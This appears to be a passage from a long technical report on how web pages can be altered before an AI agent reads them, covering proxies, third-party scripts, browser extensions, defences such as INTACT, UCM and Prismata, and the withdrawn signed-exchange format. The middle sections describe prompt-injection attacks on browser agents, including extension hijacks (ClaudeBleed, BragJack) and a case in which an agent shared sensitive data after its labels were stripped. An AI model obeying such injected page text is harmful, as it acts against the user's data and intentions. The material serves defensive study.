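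If the publisher leaves the directive out, proxies may transform the page. The HTTP standard, reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, allows a proxy that has done so to change the status code from 200 to 203, "Non-Authoritative Information". An agent could use this code to detect a transformation, but proxies don't have to send it. An older header, Warning, could also report a transformation, but the IETF dropped it from the current caching standard because caches and intermediaries did not add it in practice.

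The `no-transform` directive clearly applies to an office proxy. Its wording also covers a CDN, since the HTTP standard counts gateways as intermediaries. But a publisher that marks its pages `no-transform` and also turns on Markdown conversion gives its CDN conflicting instructions. Cloudflare's documentation for Markdown conversion doesn't mention `no-transform`, so a manufacturer that relies on the directive should request its own notice as Markdown and check what the CDN returns.

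The rule is weaker further along the path. The caching standard's requirements do not necessarily apply to what an application does with a page after retrieving it, so the harness is free to strip or shorten the notice. The operator of a conversion service can argue that the service is an application too, because it fetches the page as a client and delivers a new document. A relay may never receive the directive, since a harness usually passes on the text of a page without its headers.

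Even where the directive applies, the operator decides whether to comply. When Reschke (2014) tested the data-saving proxies that Google and Opera then ran for their browsers' users, both compressed pages despite the directive. Michael Piatek of Google confirmed this to Reschke, and argued that misconfigured sites often mark everything no-transform and that compression is typically benign. The breach was mild because compression loses no information, but Google had decided for itself which changes the publisher would mind. An intermediary that meant to alter the lot number could also ignore the directive, or delete it before the page reached the agent.

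## What can third-party scripts and browser extensions change after the page arrives?

Even if the recall notice reaches the buyer's computer with every lot number correct and the browser's TLS check succeeds, the page can still change before an agent working inside that browser reads it. The browser runs the scripts that came with the page and the extensions the buyer has installed, and both can alter the page.

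Scripts can add or delete elements in the browser's DOM tree or replace their text, so a script on the manufacturer's page could change 4471 in the notice to 4477. No network check will catch the change, since both the notice and the script arrived exactly as their servers sent them. A publisher can specify the digest a script must match, but the digest covers only the script's code, not the text the script writes into the page.

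What a script can access depends on how the publisher included it. Under a browser rule called the same-origin policy, code from one origin can't read or alter documents from another, so an advertisement in its own frame (a separate document inside the page) can't read or alter the notice. But a script that the publisher loads directly into its page runs with the page's own origin, even if it came from another company's server, and the browser treats everything it writes as the manufacturer's content. The model can't distinguish the script's additions from the manufacturer's text either, because the text or screenshot it receives doesn't record where each element came from.

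### Parties the publisher invited

Publishers load other companies' scripts to show advertisements, count visitors, play videos or ask for consent to cookies. Those scripts may load others. Iqbal cites a study in which about half of websites displayed content that they had not loaded themselves.

A third-party script can also display a stranger's text, even when its supplier is honest. Iqbal built an example page that compared quotes from four insurers, each supplied by the insurer's own script. Insurer B's script also displayed promotional text submitted by brokers. An attacker who could only submit this text, without running code or using a stolen password, added a note asking AI assistants to open Insurer B's quote instead of Insurer A's. When the user asked for Insurer A's quote, a conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, opened Insurer B's.

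WebMCP is a standard that lets a web page register functions, or tools, that an agent can call. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) points out that the site's own code, its advertising scripts and its analytics scripts share one origin and can all use this interface. The current specification sets no explicit boundary between them, so a compromised advertising script could register a malicious tool and try to withdraw the site's genuine ones.

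### Extensions the user installed

An extension is a program that the user adds to the browser, such as an ad blocker or a translator. Many extensions can edit any page the user opens, and the publisher can't control this. The user often wants these changes, but an ad blocker might also hide a box of lot numbers because the box's name in the code happens to match one of the blocker's rules.

In the 2007 tripwire study, visitors' own software accounted for most of the altered pages. *DOMtegrity* (2019) tested a large set of extensions from the Chrome and Firefox stores by installing them one at a time and opening a test page with each. Fifteen percent modified the page's DOM, but the paper left open whether any of these changes were malicious. The figure counts each extension once, regardless of how many people use it, so one popular extension could alter more pages than hundreds of obscure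 ones. The test page, like the tripwire page, would miss an extension that acts only on certain sites.

The best-known abuse is ad injection. *Identifying Extension-based Ad Injection via Fine-grained Web Content Provenance* (2018) describes how an extension adds its own advertisements to a publisher's page, sometimes removes the existing ones, and diverts the revenue to the extension's author. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, August 2026) reports on more than 19 Chrome and Edge extensions that attacked users directly, disabling security controls to inject malicious code and steal saved logins. An extension that can insert ads or malicious code into the recall notice can also insert a sentence addressed to AI assistants.

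### Disclosed attacks on AI assistants

Researchers have shown several times since 2025 that an extension can interfere directly with an AI assistant. LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack called Man-in-the-Prompt in July 2025. A chatbot's input box is usually part of a web page, and LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that an extension with scripting access to that page can read the user's question or write its own. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX tested the method on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, and even extensions without special permissions could use it. The weakness is in the access that browsers give extensions, so no AI company could remove it by changing its model.

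In April 2026, LayerX found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, later known as ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking who had put the script there, so another extension could give Claude orders. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that LayerX's researcher Aviad Gispan used the flaw to share files from Google Drive, send emails as the user and copy private source code. The researchers also changed what Claude saw by removing the labels that marked information as sensitive, then asked Claude to share that information. Claude complied, as nothing on the altered screen showed that it should refuse.

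LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April, and Anthropic replied a day later that it was already fixing it. The 6 May fix added approval steps for privileged actions, but Gispan could still take over the agent in some situations. Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so another extension could no longer send Claude arbitrary text. Manifold Security then found that an extension could still start those tasks, including three that read the user's email, latest document or calendar. By default, users have to approve the task first, but not if they have switched on the mode that lets Claude act without asking. Anthropic closed Manifold's report as part of the earlier problem. The Hacker News (2026) examined the release current on 14 July and found the gap still open.

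In the widest demonstration, in September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that one malicious extension could take over the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Weizman called the attack BragJack. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the extension needed only the permissions people usually give an ad blocker. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the extension gave the agent its own complete set of instructions, and that the demonstrations included reading local files and sending out a summary of the user's emails. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and other vendors paid bounties.

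All of these were demonstrations by researchers, and each required the user to have already installed the malicious extension. An agent that runs on an AI company's servers and fetches pages from there never runs the user's extensions, so the risk is to agents that use the same browser as the extensions.

### Recording who wrote each element

A page's text doesn't reliably show who wrote it, but the browser runs every script and could in principle record which one made each change. INTACT, the system Iqbal proposed in October 2026, keeps such a record in an ordinary copy of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Before the page's own scripts start, INTACT adds a script that wraps the functions other scripts use to create and edit elements. Each time a script calls one of these functions, the wrapper identifies and records the calling script.

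INTACT identifies a script by its owner's domain, its address and a hash of its code. If a script generates more code while it runs, INTACT traces that code back to the script. When it can't identify the script that created or modified an element, it treats the element as untrusted. This happened for 1.58 percent of the elements that scripts created or modified. INTACT also records what each element can do, such as open another page if it's a link or send data if it's a form.

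Iqbal tested INTACT's record on the landing pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. The browser's standard attribution assigns an element to a third party only if the element sits in a third party's frame or loads a file from a third party. That rule attributed an average of 10 percent of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT's record attributed 22.7 percent. The browser credited 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the site itself, and these elements appeared on 86 percent of the pages.

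Third-party scripts also modified the site's own elements on 65.8 percent of pages, and elements created by another third party on 44.6 percent. These modifications include changes to settings and click handlers as well as text, so the figures don't measure how often scripts rewrote text. But a script that can attach a click handler to the manufacturer's paragraph can also rewrite its text.

Many of the misattributed elements were interactive. The browser's attribution missed 90.3 percent of the third-party elements that accept typed text and 92.2 percent of those that submit forms. Defences that rely on origin can therefore miss third-party content. Chrome's agent, for example, hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the user's task, but this check doesn't catch text that a third party's script has written into the main page.

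### Planning one element at a time

When a model reads a whole page, a sentence in an advertisement can cause it to press a button elsewhere. INTACT gives the model one element per call, including the element's code and text, along with the user's request and a short log of the operations the model has chosen so far. It includes no text from other elements. The model outputs whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select an option. INTACT's code applies that output only to that element. If the element is a note with instructions to press the site's "Buy" button, the model can at most click the note.

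A page may contain thousands of elements, so INTACT first divides it into chunks of about 1,500 characters and has the model choose the chunk that best suits the task. It then goes through that chunk element by element. The harness carries out the resulting plan but blocks any step the element doesn't support, such as a click on a plain heading. It prompts the user before acting on an element that a third party created or changed.

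To test the design, Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 pages and told the model to behave like an agent that obeys injected instructions. In half the attacks, the instructions were to act on somebody else's element, such as by clicking a link on the site. In the other half, they were to type data from the page into the attacker's own text box. A conventional planner followed the attack on 797 pages (73.1 percent). With INTACT, 140 attacks (12.8 percent) got past the planner.

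In 132 of those 140 attacks, the attacker asked the agent to fill in the attacker's text box. The most common failure was a click on the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step of a form when viewed on its own. In the other eight, the planner proposed a click on the attacker's note, which the harness would reject because a note can't be clicked. INTACT's planner never copied the data the attacker wanted, because the model had no access to that data when deciding what to do with the text box. The conventional planner copied it in 63.2 percent of text-box attacks.

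The two headline rates count the same kind of event, but the resulting harm differs. A conventional agent carries out the planned step, whereas an attack that gets past INTACT's planner leads at most to a consent request, so the final protection is the user's judgment. INTACT would have asked for consent on 112 of the 1,091 harmless tasks. More than half of these cases involved a cookie dialog, and 22 involved a second domain owned by the site itself. Users who mostly see harmless requests may learn to approve them without reading them.

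Isolation also makes the agent slower and less capable. The median plan took 83 seconds instead of 2.5 and cost about twice as much, though still less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel could reduce the time to about 12.5 seconds, but nobody has built that version. The planner also can't compare values in different elements, such as two prices.

Iqbal estimates that INTACT loses functionality on 3.7 percent of tasks, those where a model acting as judge rated the conventional plan appropriate and INTACT's plan inappropriate. The judge could reach a verdict on both plans for only 611 of the 1,091 tasks, and among those the share is 6.5 percent. The judge was the same model that made the plans, and nobody carried out the plans to test them.

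### What INTACT takes on trust

INTACT assumes the browser and the harness are sound and the publisher is honest. It trusts everything the site's own server and scripts deliver. If the manufacturer serves customer comments from its own server with the notice, INTACT counts a malicious comment as the manufacturer's text. It also counts a supplier's feed as the manufacturer's text if the manufacturer's script fetches and displays it. Iqbal suggests marking a script as untrusted once it has received third-party data, but has not implemented this.

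The recording script runs inside the page and has the same powers as the page's other scripts, so another script could tamper with it. Moving the recording into the browser would prevent this, and earlier research projects have modified browsers in a similar way.

INTACT also does little for the buyer whose lot number has changed. Its threat model excludes attackers whose scripts run in the main page, because such a script can act there without an agent's help. Every task in the tests ended in an action such as a click, and none required the agent to answer a question from what it had read. If an advertising script changed 4471 to 4477, INTACT would record that a third party had changed the text, but its harness asks for consent only before actions, and the model doesn't see the record. A harness that showed the record to the buyer could at least warn that someone other than the manufacturer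 had edited the list.

### Labelling regions by likely author

Two designs from July 2026 label parts of the page without recording which script wrote them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, called UCM. The site's owner marks regions they can't vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements, and UCM replaces those regions with placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs something from a hidden region, it asks a second, isolated model. That model can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so its answer can't carry an injected instruction to the agent.

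The agent can still receive a false answer. If the list of lots is in a hidden region, the agent might ask the second model whether it includes lot 4471. An attacker who controls that region can make the second model falsely answer "no", which is a valid reply. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that wrong values are a known limitation of this type of defence.

If the owner provides no labels, a language model can infer them from the page's structure after the system removes all the text. When checked against labels made by hand, the model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7 percent on Booking, and about 10 percent on GitLab, a code-sharing site.

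Nikolić and colleagues also measured the effect of one wrong label. They planted instructions in the descriptions of GitLab issues (reports of bugs or requests). The attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time without a defence, 8 percent with a warning in the agent's prompt, and never with correct masking. When the researchers wrongly labelled the issue description as trusted, the success rate rose to 6 percent. The test used only 12 attack goals, so the difference between 6 and 8 percent means little. With the wrong label, the agent reads the attacker's text and its safety depends on the model's own resistance, just as it would without masking, so stronger attacks could succeed more often.

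*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) uses a language model to label content by its likely author, so the site's owner doesn't have to supply labels. The four categories are the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. Prismata starts at the top of the DOM and labels each element before showing the model anything inside it, so a heading such as "Reviews" can determine the label before the model reads any reviews. Nothing inside an untrusted element can receive a more trusted label than that element. Prismata removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only.

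A separate check decides whether the task needs each button or link, using a model that is given only that element and the elements enclosing it. In a sample of real pages, 1.2 percent of untrusted elements enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and only 0.1 percent did so without an earlier clue such as a heading. In tests with malicious pop-ups, Prismata reduced the attackers' success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. The agent completed 26.6 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 29.9 percent.

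Villa and Tan compared the models' labels with an expert's on 20 captured pages. For every model they tried, the expert agreed with the model on more than 93 percent of the elements its labels let through. They warn that such an average can hide one wrong label on a critical element, though Prismata's limits on actions may still contain the damage.

| Design | How it decides who wrote an element | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
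|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT | Records which script created or changed it | 73.1% | 12.8%, at most as consent requests |
| UCM | The site's owner labels regions, or a model infers the labels | 17% | 0%, or 6% with one wrong label |
| Prismata | A model infers the type of author from the page's structure | 85.5% | 0.7% |

The rates come from different attacks and models, so we can't use them to rank the designs. INTACT's test was unusually harsh because the model was instructed to obey the attacker.

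UCM and Prismata can treat a customer's comment as untrusted even though it came from the manufacturer's server, which INTACT can't do. But if an advertising script writes a sentence into the middle of the notice, UCM and Prismata can detect it only through a label or a structural clue, whereas INTACT records the script directly. A harness could combine the two methods and distrust any element that either one flags. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a later masking system, already separates labelling from enforcement. It enforces labels that people write by hand for each site, but it could take them from another source.

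### Whether any design covers extensions

None of these defences for agents covers a malicious extension. INTACT doesn't yet record content that extensions inject, though Iqbal says it could. UCM's guarantees exclude attackers who rewrite the DOM while the page is running. Prismata assumes that any script an attacker supplies stays inside a sealed frame, but an extension's script doesn't. *WebMCP-Phalanx* explicitly excludes extensions because they run with different privileges from the page's scripts.

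Older work on ordinary browsing does cover extensions. The 2018 study of ad injection traced content on a page back to the extension responsible. *DOMtegrity*, which was designed specifically against malicious extensions, has the publisher include a script that detects changes to the DOM. The main difficulty is that a strict version would reject every extension in the paper's 15 percent figure, including the ones the user wants. *DOMtegrity* suggests a more flexible policy that permits some changes. Even then, the method protects only pages whose publishers have adopted it.

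*Accountable Javascript Code Delivery* (2022) explains why the publisher can't solve this alone. Its design lets a developer vouch for the code a site delivers, but the developer can't vouch for what a visitor's extensions might add. The prototype, itself an extension, couldn't distinguish the site's code from code that other extensions had injected. Closer integration with the browser could make that possible. Until browsers pass this information to agents, the simplest protection for the buyer is to run the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions.

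## Could signed exchanges have let an agent verify a page from any source?

TLS protects the recall notice only within each connection, so the agent has to trust every machine that receives the notice and passes it on. A signed exchange would have put a signature on the notice itself. The agent could then have checked its copy against a certificate for the manufacturer's domain without trusting whoever delivered it, whether the copy came from the manufacturer's server, a search engine's cache, an AI company's index or a memory stick.

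Google built this format into Chrome and Google Search, and Cloudflare offered to sign its customers' pages automatically. Both companies have since given up most of that work. The format is still worth studying because its designers and critics worked out in detail what a signature on a web page can prove.

### Inside a signed exchange

An exchange is a request for a page together with the response. In Yasskin's draft, a signed exchange is a file that holds the page's address, the response headers, the page and a signature. The signature covers the page through a digest in one of the headers. The digest method processes the page in pieces of at most 16,384 bytes, so a browser can check and show the top of a long page before the rest arrives.

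Several fields accompany the signature. The draft includes an example for a page on example.com:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| date | 1511128380 | Start of validity: 19 November 2017, 21:53 UTC |
| expires | 1511733180 | End of validity: 26 November 2017, 21:53 UTC |
| integrity | digest/mi-sha256 | Names the header that holds the page's digest |
| cert-sha256 | A 32-byte digest | Identifies the certificate |
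| cert-url | An address on example.com | Shows where to fetch the certificate |
| validity-url | An address on example.com | Shows where to get a newer signature or learn of a newer version |

The two times count seconds from the start of 1970. They are 604,800 seconds (seven days) apart, the longest period the draft allows. The signature covers every field in the table except the certificate's address and the integrity field, which points to a signed header. Because the address isn't signed, a cache can replace it with the address of its own copy of the certificate.

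Suppose the manufacturer signs the notice, with lot 4471 on it, at nine o'clock on a Monday. On Wednesday the buyer's agent gets a copy from a search engine's cache. Software that follows the draft then makes these checks:

1. It reads the two times. The present moment must fall between them, and they must be no more than seven days apart.
2. It fetches the certificate, computes its SHA-256 digest and compares the result with the digest in the signature's fields.
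3. It reassembles the data that the manufacturer signed, including the page's address, the response headers and both times, and verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. It computes the digest of the notice and compares it with the digest in the signed headers.
5. It confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate for the manufacturer's domain, and that the certificate contains a special extension, CanSignHttpExchanges.
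6. It looks for a recent statement from the authority that the certificate is still good, and for promises from public logs to list the certificate.
7. It rejects the exchange if the headers forbid shared caches from storing the page or try to set a cookie.

If the cache changes 4471 to 4477, the fourth check fails. If it also replaces the digest in the headers, the third check fails, because the cache can't create a valid signature without the private key. Adding a sentence addressed to AI assistants would make the checks fail in the same way. The cache also can't pass off a different signed page from the manufacturer as the recall notice, because the signature covers the address.

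The extension ensures that sites choose to accept the risks of signing. An authority may issue a certificate with the extension only if the domain permits it in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The certificate may be valid for no more than 90 days. Browsers must refuse it for ordinary TLS connections, which discourages publishers from using one key for both signing pages and securing connections.

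The signature covers the HTML that the manufacturer published, so an agent's harness would have had to check the notice before converting it to text. A Markdown version from a service such as Cloudflare's would have needed its own signature. If an AI company had checked the file on its servers and passed only the text to the agent's developer, the developer would still have had to trust the company.

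When a signature expires, a cache can request a new one for the same version from the validity address, without downloading the page again. In another of the draft's examples, the reply contains a new seven-day signature for the old version and also indicates that a newer version of about 5.6 megabytes is available. An AI company's index could therefore have kept an unchanged notice for months and still offered a signature less than a week old.

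### Old notices and private pages

The manufacturer can't withdraw a signature. Suppose the nine o'clock notice lists lots up to 4470. At ten the manufacturer adds lot 4471 and signs the new version, but the old file stays valid until nine o'clock the following Monday. Anyone who kept a copy can give it to the buyer's agent, which security engineers call a replay. Every check succeeds, and the agent tells the buyer that lot 4471 isn't on the list.

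The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee concerned with the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on the format in July 2019. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Exploring Synergy between Content Aggregation* (Thomson and Nottingham, 2020) explains that a signed exchange does not assure liveness. The agent learns that the manufacturer signed the notice within the past week, but not whether the manufacturer would still send it now. Participants also pointed out that publishers often have legal duties to correct or remove content, which is harder when others can keep distributing a valid copy.

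Supporters of the format answered that ordinary caches also serve old pages, sometimes for longer than a week. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied in a position paper that on the ordinary web, the publisher sets how long caches may keep a page, and readers mostly get outdated copies by accident. With signed exchanges, an attacker can choose whichever valid version is most useful, so a dishonest seller of heaters would choose the notice without lot 4471.

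The attacker has even more choice if a page consists of several files, because the publisher signs each file separately. If the recall notice loads its list of lots from a second file, the attacker can combine today's notice with last Thursday's list. The workshop's participants acknowledged this weakness, and the format's designers intended to fix it.

An agent could guard against replay by checking at the validity address whether its version is still current. That address must belong to the same site as the page, so the answer comes over TLS from the manufacturer's server or its CDN. If the old notice is dangerously wrong, the manufacturer can withhold a new signature there, which signals clients to stop using that version. Mozilla objected that such requests cancel much of the format's speed advantage. An agent advising on a purchase could tolerate the delay, but if it can reach the manufacturer's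 site, it can usually fetch the current notice from there.

Shorter signature lifetimes would reduce the risk without an extra request. Yasskin advises publishers to consider making signatures expire sooner than cached copies do. A manufacturer that changes its notice every hour could sign it for one hour at a time, but would then have to produce 168 signatures a week to keep the notice valid.

A server should not sign everything it sends, because some pages are made for one logged-in customer. Yasskin warns that an attacker could get a signed page of this kind through their own account and forward it to mislead somebody else. If the manufacturer signed a page that told one customer "none of your heaters are affected", the signature would still be valid when another customer's agent read the page, although the statement might be false for that customer.

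Cloudflare's *Signed exchanges caveats* describes how its automatic service reduced this risk. Cloudflare removed cookies from the request before fetching a page for signing, and it refused to sign a response that set a cookie or prohibited shared caching. But it still told the site which country the request came from, so a cache that fetched the notice from America could have received a signed list of only the American lots and later delivered it to a German buyer's agent.

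These precautions excluded some pages that would have benefited from a signature. Cloudflare did not sign pages whose headers required caches to recheck them before every use, a sensible setting for an urgent recall notice. It also rejected any response with the Strict-Transport-Security header, which sites use to make browsers always connect with encryption.

### Stolen keys and false certificates

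Someone who steals an ordinary TLS key still has to get between the manufacturer and its visitors, for example by tampering with DNS or internet routing, and the manufacturer can watch for both. With a stolen signing key, the thief can sign a false recall notice and offer it from any website, and Yasskin's draft contains no reliable way for the manufacturer to notice. Clients could help by contacting the validity address, where unexpected requests might alert the manufacturer, but this would also reveal to it some of what their users read.

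An intruder with brief access to the signing system can sign pages with future dates and use them weeks later, without ever stealing the key. The draft therefore requires the certificate authority to revoke a signing certificate after even one unauthorised signature. An ordinary TLS certificate generally doesn't need to be revoked if an intruder used the signing system but never obtained the key.

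A certificate authority can also mistakenly issue a signing certificate to the wrong person. Yasskin estimated that the harm could last 16 days. A public log may take one day to publish the certificate. After the domain's owner reports it, the authority has up to five days to revoke it. The authority's last statement that the certificate is good may then remain valid for another ten days.

The estimate assumes that the owner watches the logs and reports the certificate immediately. It may be slightly too high for software that follows the draft strictly, because that software accepts the authority's statements only if they last less than seven days, which would bring the total below 13 days. But if the authority broke its own rules and signed statements with future dates, the false certificate could remain usable for much longer. An offline reader who receives the notice on a memory stick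 may not learn of the revocation at all.

In *Intent to Ship*, Ueno (2019) announced Google's plan to release the feature in Chrome and acknowledged these risks. Google mainly answered that each site accepts them by obtaining the special certificate. Andrew Ayer objected on the Chromium developers' mailing list that an attacker might obtain that certificate without the site's consent. He listed five flaws from recent years that had let people get certificates for other people's domains. To use such a certificate, an attacker had also needed to redirect the site's traffic, but signed exchanges would remove that requirement.

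Ayer proposed requiring a DNS record in which the domain's owner permits signing certificates, and limiting those certificates to a lifetime of 7 to 14 days. Clint Wilson of DigiCert, a certificate authority, preferred 7 to 10 days but considered even 30 to 90 days a substantial improvement. Yasskin welcomed both ideas, and the 2020 draft requires the DNS record and limits certificates to 90 days. The record can prevent a certificate authority's mistake only if the authority checks for it. If revocation fails, the 90-day limit gives an attacker more time to exploit a false certificate than Ayer's proposed limit would.

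Leaked keys also cause a problem for anyone who wants lasting evidence. Ordinary TLS leaves the agent with no proof of what it read, so a signed file seems like something the buyer could produce in a dispute a year later. Eric Lawrence of Microsoft reported interest in this use, which would let a reader confirm that a site had once served a page it no longer offers.

The workshop's participants considered a related dispute in which a public figure claimed that somebody had altered old content held by the Internet Archive. They concluded that signatures alone would not settle such cases, although some had initially thought they would. Publishers can't be expected to keep old keys secure for many years, and anyone who later obtains a key can sign a false page with an old date. Keeping copies in several independent archives, or recording them in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, would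 make such forgery harder.

### Who signed the page

The manufacturer could have made its own signatures, but Cloudflare's automatic service made them for its customers. According to Cloudflare's *Enable Automatic Signed Exchange*, Cloudflare had to carry the site's traffic, manage its certificates and run the domain's nameservers, which answer DNS queries about the domain. Cloudflare then signed the version of the page that left its servers.

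That signature would have protected the recall notice from changes by a search engine's cache but not by Cloudflare, because Cloudflare signed the version it sent, which could differ from the one the engineer wrote. If a faulty edge script had changed 4471 to 4477 before Cloudflare signed the notice, the agent would have successfully verified a notice with the wrong number, and so would anyone who checked the agent's work.

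Signing at the CDN let a manufacturer keep using CDN features that alter pages, such as removing spaces or inserting a timing script. Changing a single byte of a page breaks its signature, so a manufacturer that signed its own pages before the CDN handled them would have had to turn these features off.

Signing at the source would have protected pages better. Yasskin suggests that publishers sign pages offline, when a trusted author submits content, rather than whenever an unknown reader requests a page. The manufacturer could then keep the key on a machine that the CDN can't reach. Mozilla objected to the format but thought this might let a CDN host a site without being able to impersonate it. It added that CDNs had mostly shown "more disdain than interest" in the idea.

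Even then, the agent would have had to refuse unsigned pages. Otherwise, a CDN with an ordinary TLS certificate for the manufacturer's domain could drop the signature, change the lot number and send the notice as a normal web page, which the agent would accept. To reject that page, the agent would have to know that the manufacturer signs all its recall notices, and Yasskin's draft provides no way for a site to announce this.

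The signature would also have belonged to the manufacturer, not the engineer. Mozilla pointed out that a site can't limit a signing key to some of its pages. If the manufacturer gave the key to a marketing agency for advertising pages, the agency could also use it to sign a false recall notice.

The draft allows other parties to add their own signatures. In its example, a third party checks or processes the page and signs it 78 minutes after the publisher, with a signature valid for four days. A product safety regulator could have vouched for the list of lots in this way. Its signature would not replace the manufacturer's, but an agent that knew the regulator's key could require both. The regulator might then catch an error introduced by the CDN before signing.

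### Google's case and Mozilla's objections

Google developed signed exchanges mainly for people who click on search results. It had introduced Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP), a restricted page format that Google could store and deliver quickly from its own servers. When a reader opened a newspaper article this way, the browser showed Google's address instead of the newspaper's. The Chromium Blog (2018) presented signed exchanges as the solution. If the newspaper signed the article with a key for its domain, the browser could show the newspaper's address no matter which cache delivered it.

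The format also let Google Search load a result before the reader clicked on it. If the browser loaded the article directly from the newspaper, the newspaper would learn about a reader who might never visit its site. Loading it from Google's cache avoided this, and Google already knew which results it had shown. Figures presented at the workshop suggested that pages opened much faster, but the figures combined the effects of early loading, early rendering and the AMP format. Nobody had measured how much signed exchanges contributed on their own.

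Mozilla used the term "origin substitution" for showing a site's content under the site's name without contacting the site. It examined the security risks at length and considered most of them minor or well managed. It worried mainly that search engines and social networks would gain more power over publishers. A search engine that delivers pages itself can set conditions for them and give publishers who comply a higher ranking. Mozilla also feared that publishers would sign only a few versions of each page, which would suit people with common browsers and neglect everyone else. It classified the format as harmful until more information became available.

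Publishers at the workshop had felt this kind of pressure. Several said they would not produce AMP pages if Google Search didn't give those pages a privileged position. Berjon, in a submission for The New York Times, argued that people should ask whether AMP had been useful, and to whom, before solving the problems it had created.

Yasskin disagreed in a submission for Chrome, arguing that the choice of packaging format was unlikely to affect how search engines rank pages, or the power this gives them over publishers. Other participants thought the format might even reduce Google's control. Google had a reason to restrict the code in AMP pages because it ran under the name of Google's cache. If pages were signed, their code would run under the publisher's name, so Google might allow more of it. The workshop had 27 participants, few of them from publishers, and reached no firm conclusions.

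Some participants also asked why a cache of signed pages should cause more concern than a CDN, since both deliver other people's content. One answer was that a CDN usually has a contract with the publisher, so their interests are more likely to align. A cache may deliver signed pages without one. The signature would stop the cache from changing the recall notice, but the cache could still serve the old version for the rest of the week.

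AI companies now have much the same role in this debate as the search engines. If an AI company kept signed pages in its index, the buyer's agent could detect a changed lot number in the notice. But signatures would not reveal that the company had left the notice out of its index or ranked a shop's outdated copy first. Mozilla's concern about the power to select pages would therefore remain even if every page in the index were authentic.

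### The withdrawal

Google expanded its use of signed exchanges over several years. Google Search began linking to signed AMP pages in its cache in 2019 (Google, *Identify and fix AMP Signed Exchange errors in Search Console*, 2020). In April 2021, Google extended support in Search to all web pages (Google, 2021). Lall and Mullins, in *Signed Exchanges launched for desktop sites*, later announced support for desktop users and for some server-side personalisation. They presented the format as a way to speed up sites and load pages in advance without compromising privacy.

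Other browser makers were divided. Lawrence announced in 2019 that Microsoft expected to support signed exchanges in the next major release of Edge. Firefox did not support them, and Ueno noted public scepticism from the Safari side. According to Cloudflare's documentation, only Chromium-based browsers used them. A publisher could still send its ordinary page to everyone else, but it then had to maintain a second delivery system for part of its audience.

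Cloudflare disabled its support for signed exchanges in October 2025 and later declared the feature at end of life. Because the feature was already off, Cloudflare expected no change in customers' traffic.

Google Search followed on 1 July 2026. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026), Search now sends readers of AMP pages directly to the publisher's site, so publishers no longer need to update Google's cache or configure signed exchanges. Google gave simplicity and lower maintenance as its reasons. The notice doesn't mention ordinary pages, which Google's former guide also covered. The guide's web address now leads to the general list of documentation updates.

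Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, then announced in *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026) that it would stop issuing signing certificates within a day or two of that date. It said the standard "was not widely adopted" and that nobody was developing it further, so it was diverging from the rest of the web's certificate system. It did not cite a broken signature method or an attack.

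Browser makers and publishers judged the format largely by how fast pages opened for human readers, so the reasons for its withdrawal are weak evidence about whether agents would have benefited. A browser already connected to the manufacturer's site gains little from a signature on the notice. An agent that reads a copy from an index or a conversion service would gain more, but such agents became widespread only after most publishers had decided whether to adopt the format.

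Chrome probably still loads signed exchanges. *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*, a compatibility reference from Can I use, listed support in Chromium-based browsers in 2024. Chromium's *RendererSideContentDecoding* describes a code change that lets the browser keep decoding these files. Microsoft's *Enable Signed HTTP Exchange (SXG) support* says that Edge, which uses Chromium's code, accepts them unless an administrator disables the feature. Chrome Platform Status doesn't list them among the features to be deprecated or removed in Chrome 153. None of this guarantees that Chrome will keep supporting them.

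Getting a new certificate is the more immediate obstacle. If Google Trust Services kept to its timetable and the 90-day limit, its last signing certificates will expire around the end of December 2026. DigiCert had built support for such certificates by 2019, but it is unclear whether it or any other public authority still issues them. A publisher without a valid certificate can still create a file in the right format, but a browser that follows the draft will reject the file's signature.

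The format would also need newer keys. Yasskin's draft excludes RSA, a common type of key, and the only certificate keys that every client must support use an elliptic curve called P-256. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 and urged website operators to replace their own. The draft permits clients to support other types, but someone would have to update the software and persuade an authority to issue the certificates.

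It is also unclear whether any AI agent ever checked a signed exchange. An agent that controlled a Chromium browser and opened a page from Google Search may have received one. The browser would then have checked the signature, but the model would not have seen the outcome in the page's text. A developer who wants signed pages today would have to arrange them with each publisher, perhaps using the newer HTTP Message Signatures standard, and write a harness that rejects the recall notice if its signature is missing.

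## What do integrity hashes protect, and why not the page itself?

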